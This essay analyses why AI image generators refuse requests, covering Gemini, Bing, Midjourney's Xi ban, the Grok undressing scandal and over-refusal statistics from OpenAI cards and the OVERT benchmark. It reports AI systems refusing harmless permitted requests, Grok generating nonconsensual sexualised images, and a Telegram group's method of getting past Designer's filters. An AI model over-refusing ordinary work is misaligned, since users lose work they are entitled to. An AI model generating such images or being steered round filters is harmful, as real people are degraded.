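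Four days later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias". By then the controversy had spread to Gemini's written answers, including one that treated Elon Musk's influence on society as comparable to Hitler's. Pichai promised structural changes, a better launch process and more testing.

The feature stayed off for six months. Google announced its return on 28 August 2024, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Subscribers to the Advanced, Business and Enterprise versions were to get it first, starting in English, as Google's *New in Gemini* explains. Google still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of children.

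Google says the refusals before the pause were accidental. The tuning behind the other fault was deliberate and had two aims. Albergotti notes that critics had complained that other companies' generators drew mostly white people in professional roles and stereotyped Black people. By showing a wider range of people, Google could treat people more fairly and avoid the same criticism. We can't tell from its statements how much each aim mattered.

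Google chose to pause the feature, which stopped Gemini from drawing even harmless pictures, such as a cartoon grandmother walking her dog. Google did have reasons to act besides protecting its reputation. A product that draws people of one race and refuses to draw those of another is unfair to its users, and a child could have put a false picture of the Vikings into a school project. Google may also have been unable to make a narrower fix quickly, since the improved version took half a year.

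Still, Google kept Gemini's text answers running while it worked on their faults, although they had also caused offence. Pictures spread faster than text on social media, and every new one would have prolonged the story. I would not expect a company to withdraw all pictures of people over a few inaccurate images of Vikings unless it was being publicly mocked. The pause probably protected some users from insult, but embarrassment better explains why it covered all pictures of people.

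### Gags, tape and Xi Jinping

One well-documented refusal of a political cartoon is weak evidence that the company wanted to avoid controversy, even though such refusals look like the clearest sign of it. *Images that Bing Image Creator won't create*, a post on the American legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a cartoon about social media companies claiming a free-speech right to suppress what their users say. The blogger asked Microsoft's Bing Image Creator for a man in a black T-shirt speaking through a loudspeaker to a seated crowd with gags or tape over their mouths.

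Bing drew several versions, and the blogger published one. When he returned the next day for a better picture, Bing refused the prompt because it violated the safety rules. By experimenting, he found that the gags and tape had triggered the refusal. He thinks Microsoft's software blocked anything that might turn into a picture of sexual or physical violence, even when the rest of the prompt made this absurd.

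Refusing to generate the blogger's cartoon was a mistake under Microsoft's own published rules. They prohibit pictures that "inflict harm on individuals or society", under headings that include sexual exploitation, graphic violence, hate speech and deception. A gagged crowd in a political cartoon fits none of the headings, and generating it would have been harmless. But if the gags rather than the politics triggered the refusal, Microsoft was probably trying to prevent violent or sexual pictures.

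The blogger also blames "overbroad rules written to satisfy left-leaning critics of Silicon Valley", but his experiment doesn't support that. A filter that reacts to gags would block a left-wing cartoon just as readily, and he doesn't report trying one.

Midjourney's ban on pictures of China's president, Xi Jinping, is much stronger evidence, because David Holz, the company's founder and chief executive, explained it. Midjourney imposed the ban in 2022, and Xi was the only world leader subject to one, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023). "We just want to minimize drama," Holz wrote in a chat with users. He also said the ban was not immediate and followed abuse by users, according to Fox News.

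Holz had other reasons too. He wrote that political satire is "pretty not-okay" in China and that it would at some point "endanger people in china from using the service". The last phrase is garbled, and he may have meant either that the authorities would punish Chinese users or that they would cut off access to Midjourney. The second reading fits better with another remark, which Techdirt quotes from the *Washington Post*, that Chinese people's ability to use the technology is "more important than your ability to generate satire".

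People in China benefit from access to Midjourney, and Midjourney benefits from their subscriptions. But the ban on images of Xi also applied to a user in Texas who wanted to make fun of him and was in no danger from the Chinese police. Users could still draw Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin, so the ban did not come from concern for the dignity of politicians. Midjourney treated Xi differently because his government might cause it more trouble than theirs would.

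Nover reports in *Midjourney quiets down politics* that Midjourney later began refusing pictures of Biden and Donald Trump ahead of the 2024 US election. Holz told users, "I don't really care about political speech." He seems to have wanted to avoid a nuisance, but this ban had a better justification than the one on Xi, because Midjourney could make convincing fakes of both candidates and voters might have believed them. Whatever Holz felt about politics, the ban would have prevented some deception, though it also blocked joke images of the two men.

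### Could these refusals prevent harm after all?

People have been killed over religious pictures. In January 2015, gunmen murdered 12 people in an attack on *Charlie Hebdo*, a French magazine that had published cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad. In 2020, a man murdered Samuel Paty, a French teacher who had shown some of those cartoons in class. The killers are to blame for these deaths, but a refusal that makes such an attack less likely still reduces harm. Some countries also punish blasphemy severely, so a picture that would go unnoticed elsewhere could put a user there in danger. A company may also fear an attack on its employees, which is a much more serious concern than damage to its name.

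This justifies caution about a small number of subjects. It does not obviously justify refusing a cartoon of a bishop stuck in a revolving door or a joke about a television preacher's private jet. OpenAI could answer that it would be wrong to protect only those religions whose extremists have attacked cartoonists, because that would reward violence and single out one faith. That is a respectable reason for a broad rule, but the rule also blocks many jokes that would never have endangered anyone.

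Mocking a religion can also be a way to harass its followers. A user might generate a degrading picture of Muhammad and send it to the only Muslim family in the village, and refusing to draw it could spare them some misery. Companies already have rules for attacks on believers, such as Microsoft's hate-speech rule, which lists religious affiliation, and OpenAI's separate "Hate" category. If those filters work, the religious satire that remains should mostly be jokes about figures, institutions and beliefs.

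But the boundary is not that neat. In 2005 the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* published a drawing of Muhammad with a bomb in his turban. Its defenders considered it a comment on terrorism committed in the name of Islam, while many Muslims thought it portrayed all of them as terrorists. A company that wants to block hateful pictures has to decide whether to block drawings like this one, and some cases in OpenAI's "Other" category may be equally difficult.

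A company may not want to make offensive things even when they pose no danger. A printer can turn down a blasphemous poster without proving that it would injure anybody, and the customer can try another printer. OpenAI sells its chatbot to schools and families as well as to satirists, and some of them would prefer a product that doesn't mock their faith. I find this a persuasive defence of the company's right to choose. But it defends filtering to protect the company's reputation, and doesn't justify telling the cartoonist that the request broke a safety rule. It would be more honest for the company to say "We prefer not to make this kind of picture."

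The printer comparison also works less well as the company grows. People make billions of pictures a week with OpenAI's tools, so its staff's idea of good taste affects far more jokes than any printer's could. Users can still go to a competitor, unless all the competitors have adopted the same rule.

Motives are also hard to know. Albergotti concluded that nobody at Google had set out to draw the Pope as a woman and that the company had made technical errors while trying to reduce bias, though Gemini's pictures convinced many people that it had a political agenda. The blogger's gagged crowd and Jang's examples raise the same difficulty. In all these cases, an outsider could attribute the refusal to fear of bad press, but a badly adjusted filter would explain it just as well.

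That leaves the ban on Xi as the best-supported example of a refusal that served the company. Holz made the rule, said it was partly to avoid drama, and applied it to Xi while allowing images of other leaders. His concern for users in China may have been genuine, but it cannot explain why Midjourney also refused users elsewhere. He was probably trying in large part to protect access to China, so "reputation" is too narrow a word for the company's interest.

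Google's pause is a partial example of a refusal that protects the company's name, because the product was faulty. Refusing the mildest religious satire is a likely example, since preventing violence or harassment isn't a good reason to block a picture of a sleepy Saint Peter, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to confirm it. OpenAI could do so by reporting refusals of religious satire separately from refusals of fake pictures of real people, and by saying what harm it expects the satire to cause.

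## Does fear of bad publicity make companies prevent harm?

A company that fears bad publicity has a reason to refuse requests both for a cartoon of a sleepy saint and for a picture of a classmate undressed. Its fear protects people only if the pictures that would embarrass it also hurt somebody. Sometimes they do, as in January 2026, when a worldwide scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, led the company to restrict pictures that Grok had been producing by the million.

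### When the company and society want different things

Suppose a user asks for a picture that has a probability p of injuring someone outside the company, and call the size of that injury H. The expected harm is p times H, or pH. Let B stand for the picture's value to the user and anyone else who enjoys it. Society gains from a refusal when

pH > B

The company bears only part of the harm and collects only part of the value. A share r of the harm returns to it through lawsuits, fines and lost business, and it earns a share b of the value through subscriptions and advertising. It also faces an expected embarrassment, E, which is the cost of a bad news story multiplied by the chance that one appears. The company gains from a refusal when

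r·pH + E > b·B

The table applies this to two requests, using invented numbers. In both cases the company earns a fifth of the picture's value (b = 0.2).

| | Mild religious satire | Undressing a private person |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to others (pH) | 0.1 | 50 |
| Value of the picture (B) | 2 | 1 |
| Share of the harm that returns to the company (r) | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Expected embarrassment (E) | 3 | 0.02 |
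| Company's cost if it allows the picture (r·pH + E) | 3.01 | 0.07 |
| Company's earnings if it allows the picture (b·B) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Company's choice | Refuse | Allow |
| Society's loss from that choice | 1.9 | 49 |

The company refuses the satire because an angry headline would cost it far more than the user pays. It allows the fake nude because the victim will probably never sue and journalists are unlikely to hear of her. Some people would object to counting the harasser's enjoyment as a benefit. Leaving it out raises society's loss to 50 but doesn't change the company's gain of 0.2.

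If r rises from 0.001 to 0.05 in the second case, the company's cost rises to 2.52 and it refuses. Raising r above 0.0036 would be enough, as would raising E above 0.15, so publicity could in principle have the same effect as the law. Neither change helps the cartoonist, whose request the company already refuses. The company would draw the saint only if E fell below 0.39.

The formula leaves out that companies set rules for whole classes of requests, that filters cost money to build, and that a refusal can also cause a scandal, as Google found with Gemini. But it separates two pressures that are easy to confuse, since the term r·pH grows with the injury and E grows with how newsworthy the picture is.

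### Liability and moderation

Comparing pH with B resembles a test that the American judge Learned Hand applied in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. In Hand's view, an owner should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Here the precaution is a refusal, and its burden is the value of the picture the user doesn't get.

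Liability law gives companies a reason to take precautions by making them pay for the harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that lawsuits do this poorly when the injurer cannot pay for the harm or will probably escape being sued. The second problem is common with intimate deepfakes, because the victim may not know that the picture exists or which generator made it. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky later proposed that if injurers pay in only one case out of four, courts should award four times the harm. If only one deepfake victim in a thousand recovered anything, courts would have to award a thousand times the harm, which no court is likely to do.

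Making companies pay for all the harm could also go too far. If a company earned a fifth of each picture's value, paid for all the harm (r = 1) and faced no embarrassment (E = 0), it would refuse any picture whose expected harm exceeded a fifth of its value. Many of those pictures would do more good than harm. If it instead paid the same share of the harm as it earned of the value (r = b), still with no embarrassment, it would refuse only pictures expected to do more harm than good.

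For *The New Governors* (2018), the law professor Kate Klonick interviewed people who had worked on content rules at the big platforms. She wanted to know why these companies remove so much when American law rarely obliges them to. The reasons included a sense of corporate responsibility and the commercial need to keep an environment that users want to come back to.

Klonick also describes how outside pressure changes decisions. In 2016 Facebook removed a Norwegian author's post of the famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. It restored the picture after a national newspaper and Norway's prime minister protested. Publicity corrected that mistake, but most people whose posts are removed have no one so prominent to protest for them.

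In *Custodians of the Internet* (2018), Tarleton Gillespie treats moderation as part of what a platform sells. Platforms remove posts to protect users from one another and to look respectable to new users, advertisers and the public. Both aims may justify removing the same post, but they lead to different decisions when advertisers can't see an injury or dislike something harmless.

### How many pictures Grok made

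X users can summon Grok by mentioning its public account under someone else's post. In late December 2025, many began asking it to undress the people in other users' photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The rush began on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

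The Center for Countering Digital Hate produced the best-known estimate of how many of Grok's images were sexual. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated over 11 days and sorted them with the help of an AI tool. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to the full total, that gives 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

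The sample is large enough that the first figure should be within about 1% of the truth, if the tool sorted the images correctly. The figure for children rests on only 101 pictures, so the sample is consistent with anything between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

The definition of a sexualized image creates more uncertainty than the sampling. The center counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as pictures showing sexual positions or fluids, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. That would have included a woman's own swimsuit photo that she had asked Grok to brighten. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* explains that the center could not tell how many images were edits of real photographs, whether the originals were already sexual, or whether the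 people in them had agreed, because it did not look at the prompts or the original photographs.

People have since repeated the numbers without these limits. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X users generated and spread "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The center's figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and some pictures of children in swimwear may fall outside the legal definition, though they can still humiliate and frighten the child.

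The center is a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023, so a sceptic might want a second estimate, which Conger and colleagues provide. They used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The center's higher figure also includes men and children. Both estimates are well over a million images in less than two weeks.

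Most of the victims were probably not famous. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, used a Google model to label 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January. The model recognised a public figure in only 6% of them. In a separate collection of posts that mentioned Grok, 97.5% of the replies were to someone else's post, so users were usually altering or discussing other people's material.

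### What made xAI act

xAI restricted Grok twice in January. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ) it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced "technological measures" to stop Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, and applied them to subscribers too, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The table sets both steps against the pressure on the company, mostly using the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

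| Dates in January 2026 | Pressure from the press and governments | Response from Musk, X or xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | France opens an investigation; Reuters counts requests for bikini edits | Musk warns that users who make illegal content will face consequences |
| 5–7 | AI Forensics publishes its first study; governments around the world object; *Wired* reports on explicit pictures from Grok's website | X's head of product announces record engagement |
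| 8–9 | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok | X limits image generation to subscribers |
| 12–14 | The British regulator Ofcom and California open investigations; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok | X blocks edits of real people in revealing clothing |

Reporters had made the problem obvious by 2 January, when Reuters counted 102 attempts to put people into bikinis within ten minutes, according to DW. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) describes how governments were also objecting by 6 January. Yet xAI left the feature open to everybody for about another two days.

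One possible reason is that the attention was good for business. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images. Grok was still fifth among free apps in Apple's store on the day California opened its investigation, according to Sherwood News. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle links to. They have not proved it, but the engagement figures alone suggest that E can be negative for a company that advertises its chatbot as rebellious, so that bad publicity gives it a reason to allow more.

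The first restriction hardly changed the incentive to refuse. AI Forensics found that subscribers accounted for 22% of image generations before the change and virtually all afterwards. It concluded that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". In the formula, charging for the feature raises b. A paywall may still prevent some abuse, because subscribers are fewer and easier to trace. The number of images did fall considerably.

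By the time of the second restriction, two countries had blocked Grok and the British government had threatened to ban X. X would lose a whole market under a ban, but only some goodwill from an unpleasant article. The order of events suggests that publicity worked mainly by drawing in governments, which then raised r. But this is only one case, and the press and governments applied pressure at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

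AI Forensics later found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half, in the sample from 25 December to 1 January, to under 10% on 13 and 14 January. This comparison doesn't establish what caused the decline. X announced its block on revealing clothing only on 14 January, so much of the decline must have come before the announcement. xAI may have introduced filters quietly, the paywall may have changed who was requesting images, or users may have given up after reading about the scandal. AI Forensics concluded only that X had adopted "some safeguards".

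The improvement was also limited to X. Grok's own app and website, where users receive pictures in private and can choose whether to share them, still produced full nudity and sexual acts. These pictures were more explicit than anything AI Forensics had found on X. xAI may have acted first on X partly because a degrading picture posted under a woman's own photograph hurts her immediately. But a private picture can still be sent to her classmates' phones, and X was also where journalists could count the results.

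Even on X, the new filter targeted the specific requests named in complaints. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok kept making sexualised pictures of people even when users said the people pictured had not consented.

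### Investigations, fines and lawsuits

The legal consequences have taken much longer. In October 2026, Ofcom began a new phase of its investigation, in which it will decide whether X met its duty to protect people in Britain from illegal content. By then X had changed its age checks for pornography, so Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal material and the handling of complaints.

The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December. Vergnolle points out that large platforms must assess the risks of their own services every year, and that X has filed three such reports without assessing Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission has fined X €120 million, but for breaking transparency rules. The US government is backing Musk's attempt to overturn that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency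 Case*.

In the United States, California followed its investigation with a cease-and-desist letter, according to ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse*. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General reports that a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general demanded that xAI do more. The City of Baltimore (2026) sued in March under its consumer protection ordinance. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* that the two states filed the first state lawsuits on 23 November. The defendants include SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI and had warned investors in October that Virginia might sue.

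Virginia and Oregon accuse Musk's AI companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safety. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), Virginia can ask for up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon for up to $25,000. Oregon wants the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately. If the court agrees, the total could be large but would not rise with every additional undressed picture, so the penalties would discourage false promises more than they would discourage further pictures. A company could even respond by promising less. Oregon also argues that releasing Grok without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful, and that claim gives companies a better reason to build safeguards.

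Virginia alleges that the companies saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in the pictures. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that X's safety team replied that the people responsible had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that the company had acted promptly. Some users probably did evade filters on Grok's image tool, but AI Forensics found that plain requests were enough on X. The block also came two weeks after Musk's bikini post, which is hard to call prompt given what reporters had published by the third day.

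A company can keep r low by blaming users. Musk blamed them on 3 January, and in July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). Suing an abuser may deter others, and the abuser deserves much of the blame, but a lawsuit does not reduce the responsibility of the company whose software carried out the request.

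Victims have sued as well. Three teenagers in Tennessee say abusers turned photographs of them into illegal sexual material. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl.com, sued on 18 November over pictures that put her in lingerie and removed her hijab. According to Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), she alleges that when she reported the pictures, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. If this is true, X's response made another complaint less likely without reducing the injury.

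### Microsoft and Taylor Swift

Two years earlier, Microsoft had changed its filters within days. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X, and one post got more than 45 million views before X removed it. The news site 404 Media traced the pictures to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft's image generator, Designer. They got past its filters by inserting extra words into celebrities' names and describing sexual scenes without using sexual words.

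Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the pictures "alarming and terrible" in a television interview. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters, but it strengthened them. X temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name.

Microsoft had more to lose than xAI. It sells software to schools, governments and large companies, which don't want to be associated with a sex scandal, and it had never marketed Designer as "spicy". Swift also has lawyers and millions of devoted fans. Both E and r in the formula were therefore unusually high, and Microsoft acted as the formula predicts.

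A warning from inside Microsoft seems to have had less effect than press coverage. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, said he had reported a weakness in DALL·E 3, the OpenAI model behind Designer, in December 2023, and that Microsoft had told him to delete a public letter about it. OpenAI replied that his technique did not bypass its safeguards, so the Swift pictures do not prove that he was right. But when CNBC reported his wider complaints about violent and sexual pictures in March 2024, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts in the report within days, including "pro choice". OpenAI also fixed a reported weakness in June 2026 after the BBC asked about it.

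These fixes suit the companies because journalists can no longer reproduce the example, but they do not always correct the underlying fault. Blocking "pro choice" stops readers from recreating the pictures in the article. It also blocks harmless requests about abortion politics, and someone who wants a violent picture can still use other words.

The Swift fix also did little to protect private people, because Designer's users were typing names, while the danger to private people comes from uploaded photographs. In September 2023, four months before the Swift scandal, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered fake nude pictures of themselves that boys had made with a specialised app. Their case also made international news, but the app's operators were largely anonymous and had no respectable customers who might be embarrassed by the coverage.

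### Whose injuries make the news

The Grok scandal is the best evidence that publicity can protect people who are not famous. Most of the people in Bouchaud's sample were unknown to the public, and xAI's block covered all of them. In mid-2026, researchers told *Wired* that filters introduced since January appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about the stricter rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The forum users' complaints are also a good sign that the filters work.

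Publicity was also faster than the law. X blocked the edits two weeks after the rush began, while the first state lawsuits came more than ten months later. An investigation that ends in 2027 is too late to protect people who appeared in pictures in January 2026.

But Grok posted millions of images within those two weeks, and removing them took longer. Engadget reported that 29% of the sexualised pictures of children the center had found in its sample were still accessible on 15 January. The Take It Down Act's removal duty did not begin until May.

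Publicity doesn't work on every company either. A coalition of 28 groups asked Apple and Google to remove Grok from their app stores. Both companies' rules forbid apps like it, and Engadget reported that they had removed similar apps from other developers but left Grok alone. Grok's owner was a more important business partner than the maker of an obscure undressing app, and that probably mattered more to Apple and Google than a few days of criticism.

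In January, bad publicity helped women who weren't famous because Grok had posted their pictures in public. Researchers could collect 20,000 of the pictures, and a total of three million was newsworthy, though hardly any single picture would have been. Nobody outside xAI could collect a similar sample from its app. A company that learns from this scandal may refuse more requests, or it may keep the pictures private.

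Some useful safeguards are just as hard for the public to see. xAI reports suspected child abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but Harrison Dupré writes that the center has said more than 90% of xAI's reports lack the information needed to act on them. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites. Better reports and a larger team might have protected more children than a filter for the word "bikini", but neither would have attracted much attention before the scandal.

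The publicity's most lasting effect may be on the law. The EU's ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December 2026, after a year in which Grok became the standard example of the problem. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than enforcement of its existing ones, and the unfinished investigation of X supports that doubt. If regulators do enforce the ban, they will raise r for every company that sells in Europe. The teenager's classmate would then have some protection even from a generator that no journalist has written about.

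## What do mistaken refusals cost, and who pays?

Stricter filters also catch harmless requests, as Microsoft's block on the words "pro choice" did. The harm to a user can range from a minute's irritation to the loss of a paid commission. It is hard to say how common such mistakes are, partly because people disagree about what counts as one.

A refusal can be a mistake because the company's rules allow the picture or because the picture would have harmed nobody. Microsoft's refusal to draw a crowd with gagged mouths was a mistake for both reasons. If OpenAI's software refuses to draw a cartoon of a sleepy saint, it may be following OpenAI's rules even though the picture would have harmed nobody.

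A company that judges mistaken refusals by its own rules can improve its score by forbidding more. If it banned all religious satire, for example, every refusal of religious satire would count as correct. Judging refusals by harm avoids this problem, but someone has to decide what is harmful, and a studio and a parent may disagree about a birthday card with Elsa on it.

### OpenAI's figures for the GPT-4o generator

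In its March 2025 system card, OpenAI measured GPT-4o's image generator against the company's own rules. It reported one score for avoiding forbidden pictures and another for not refusing allowed requests. A perfect system would score 1 on both.

OpenAI measured the effect of letting ChatGPT's language model refuse to pass requests to the image generator, in addition to using filters that checked the prompt and the finished picture. On prompts from outside testers, these refusals raised the safety score from 0.955 to 0.971 but lowered the score for not refusing allowed requests from 0.941 to 0.856. On prompts that reflected real use, the safety score rose from 0.929 to 0.932 and the score for not refusing allowed requests fell from 0.996 to 0.993.

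The table converts these scores into cases per thousand and adds a third set of prompts, which OpenAI generated automatically from its own policies.

| Source of the prompts | Type of error | Filters alone | Filters and language model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Forbidden picture | 45 | 29 | −16 |
| Outside testers | Mistaken refusal | 59 | 144 | +85 |
| Automatic generation | Forbidden picture | 31 | 25 | −6 |
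| Automatic generation | Mistaken refusal | 101 | 170 | +69 |
| Real-world scenarios | Forbidden picture | 71 | 68 | −3 |
| Real-world scenarios | Mistaken refusal | 4 | 7 | +3 |

The language model made far more mistakes on the testers' prompts because OpenAI had asked the testers to explore sensitive subjects and let them use tricks to get around the safeguards. Even their permitted requests were therefore likely to sound suspicious. Most people who want something like a picture of a dog in a hat ask for nothing close to forbidden, so the language model is unlikely to refuse them.

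If OpenAI scored every prompt for both kinds of error, the language model wrongly refused about five allowed requests for each forbidden picture it prevented (85 divided by 16). But OpenAI may have scored only the forbidden requests for safety and only the allowed ones for mistaken refusals. In that case the two numbers are shares of different totals, and dividing them wouldn't give this ratio. OpenAI doesn't state in the card which method it used or how many requests of each kind the tests contained.

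Whether OpenAI used separate totals or a single total matters most in real use, where presumably nearly all requests are allowed. If 1,000 out of 100,000 requests were forbidden and OpenAI used separate totals, the language model would prevent 3 forbidden pictures and wrongly refuse 297 allowed requests, or 99 for each picture prevented. If OpenAI used a single total, the model would wrongly refuse one allowed request for each picture prevented. The published scores are consistent with both ratios, and a company would much prefer to defend the second.

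The totals also matter because of an odd result. With the filters alone, forbidden pictures were more common on the real-world prompts (71 per thousand) than on prompts from people trying to defeat the safeguards (45). If 7% of all everyday pictures broke OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT would have been producing them on an enormous scale. More likely, the 71 is a share of forbidden requests only, or OpenAI chose an unusually sensitive sample. The card gives some support to the second explanation, because it describes examples "from across different safety categories", which would not include an ordinary picture of a dog.

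Even "cases per thousand" is an approximation. In one category, instructions for illegal activities, OpenAI reported a safety score of 0.999 on only 25 prompts. If each prompt counted once, as a pass or a fail, no score between 0.96 and 1 would be possible. OpenAI must have averaged something finer, such as repeated attempts or partial marks from its automated grader.

The real-world test also used only written prompts, so it leaves out edits to uploaded photographs. Those edits are probably a common source of mistaken refusals, because a user's reason for changing a picture of a person may not be clear from the request.

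The language model was most cautious about violent, abusive or hateful images. It raised the rate of mistaken refusals on the testers' prompts for these images from 83 to 205 per thousand, so the model and the filters together refused about one allowed request in five. For erotic images, the rate rose only from 88 to 116. OpenAI admits that it is hard to tell "bullying and self-deprecating humor" apart, or gratuitous violence from a documentary scene. A request for a sexual image is usually easier to recognise.

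A small error rate can still affect many people. OpenAI's users now make 4 billion images a week, and three more mistaken refusals per thousand (0.3 percentage points) would come to about 12 million a week. The real figure could be much lower or higher, because the rate comes from an older generator and a sample that may not have been typical.

### What the newer system cards leave out

OpenAI did not report a rate of mistaken refusals in the cards for its April and September 2026 image models. It tested both models only with prompts meant to produce forbidden images, so the results cannot show how often the safeguards stop an ordinary user. Software that refused everything would get a perfect safety score on these tests.

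In the September card, OpenAI counts every blocked prompt as an "Unsafe Generation Blocked" and marks a higher number as better. Yet the same kind of prompt led to a harmless picture in about three quarters of cases. Some of the blocked prompts might also have produced harmless pictures if the system had finished, but the card counts those blocks as successes.

In the April test, OpenAI's grader judged 2,427 pictures harmless, but OpenAI did not publish how many of them its safeguards would have blocked by mistake. That number wouldn't describe everyday use either, but it would have been more useful than what OpenAI reported because readers could compare it with the next model's.

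Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore tell whether its generators have become more or less prone to mistaken refusals since March 2025. OpenAI's 2025 card for Sora 2 did include a rate of wrongly blocked videos. The summary of the newer Images 2.6 card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists "safety evaluations" among the contents but doesn't mention refusals.

OpenAI also takes mistakes seriously in its *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card*, published in November (OpenAI, 2026). The card describes software that detects child sexual abuse material. It has sections on precision, which is the share of flagged pictures that were flagged correctly, and on how well the software works for different demographic groups. Both kinds of information would be just as useful for the filters in ChatGPT.

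Other companies are no more forthcoming. Google's late-2025 model card for its chatbot model Gemini 3 Pro compares "unjustified refusals" with an earlier model's but doesn't give the rate itself. The comparison covers written answers, so it is little help in estimating how often image requests are mistakenly refused.

### Independent tests

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first large test of mistaken refusals by image generators. The researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, counted a refusal as mistaken if the prompt was harmless, regardless of any company's rules. They wanted prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the video game *Minecraft*.

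The researchers started with WildGuardMix, a collection of questions that includes many harmless ones chatbots tend to refuse. A Google language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, turned these questions into image requests and wrote variations. For violence and discrimination, where the existing questions were too mild or too silly, it wrote new prompts from a template. The same model then removed prompts it classified as harmful. People checked 100 prompts in each category and judged more than 92% of those the model had kept to be harmless.

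In the last step, the researchers ran each prompt eight times through Chameleon, an AI model from Meta, and kept the prompts it refused most often. This left 4,600 prompts in nine categories, including privacy, copyright, sexual content and violence. For most tests they used a sample of 200 per category, and they wrote harmful counterparts for comparison.

They tested four image models. For one of these, DALL·E 3, they tested both the version offered to developers through a programming interface (API) and the version offered to the public through ChatGPT, and the two behaved very differently.

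| Generator | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a safe result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro (Black Forest Labs) | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (Stability AI) | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

A safe result means either a refusal or a picture that at least two of three AI judges rated harmless. These rates are much higher than OpenAI's because the researchers selected prompts that an AI model would refuse. They also set FLUX1.1 Pro to its strictest tolerance setting, which may partly explain why it refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence. The table is therefore better for comparing generators than for estimating how often people run into mistaken refusals.

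Cheng and colleagues describe a "fundamental trade-off" between safety and usefulness. Across four broad groups of subjects, the generators that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.898, where 1 would be a perfect match.

But the table also has evidence that the trade-off can be avoided. The developers' version of DALL·E 3 refused about half as many harmless prompts as FLUX1.1 Pro and still produced more safe results on the harmful ones. It also beat Imagen 3 on both measures. The researchers credit a better text filter. A company with a poor filter can reduce both kinds of mistake by improving it, and only has to choose between them when it can't improve the filter any further.

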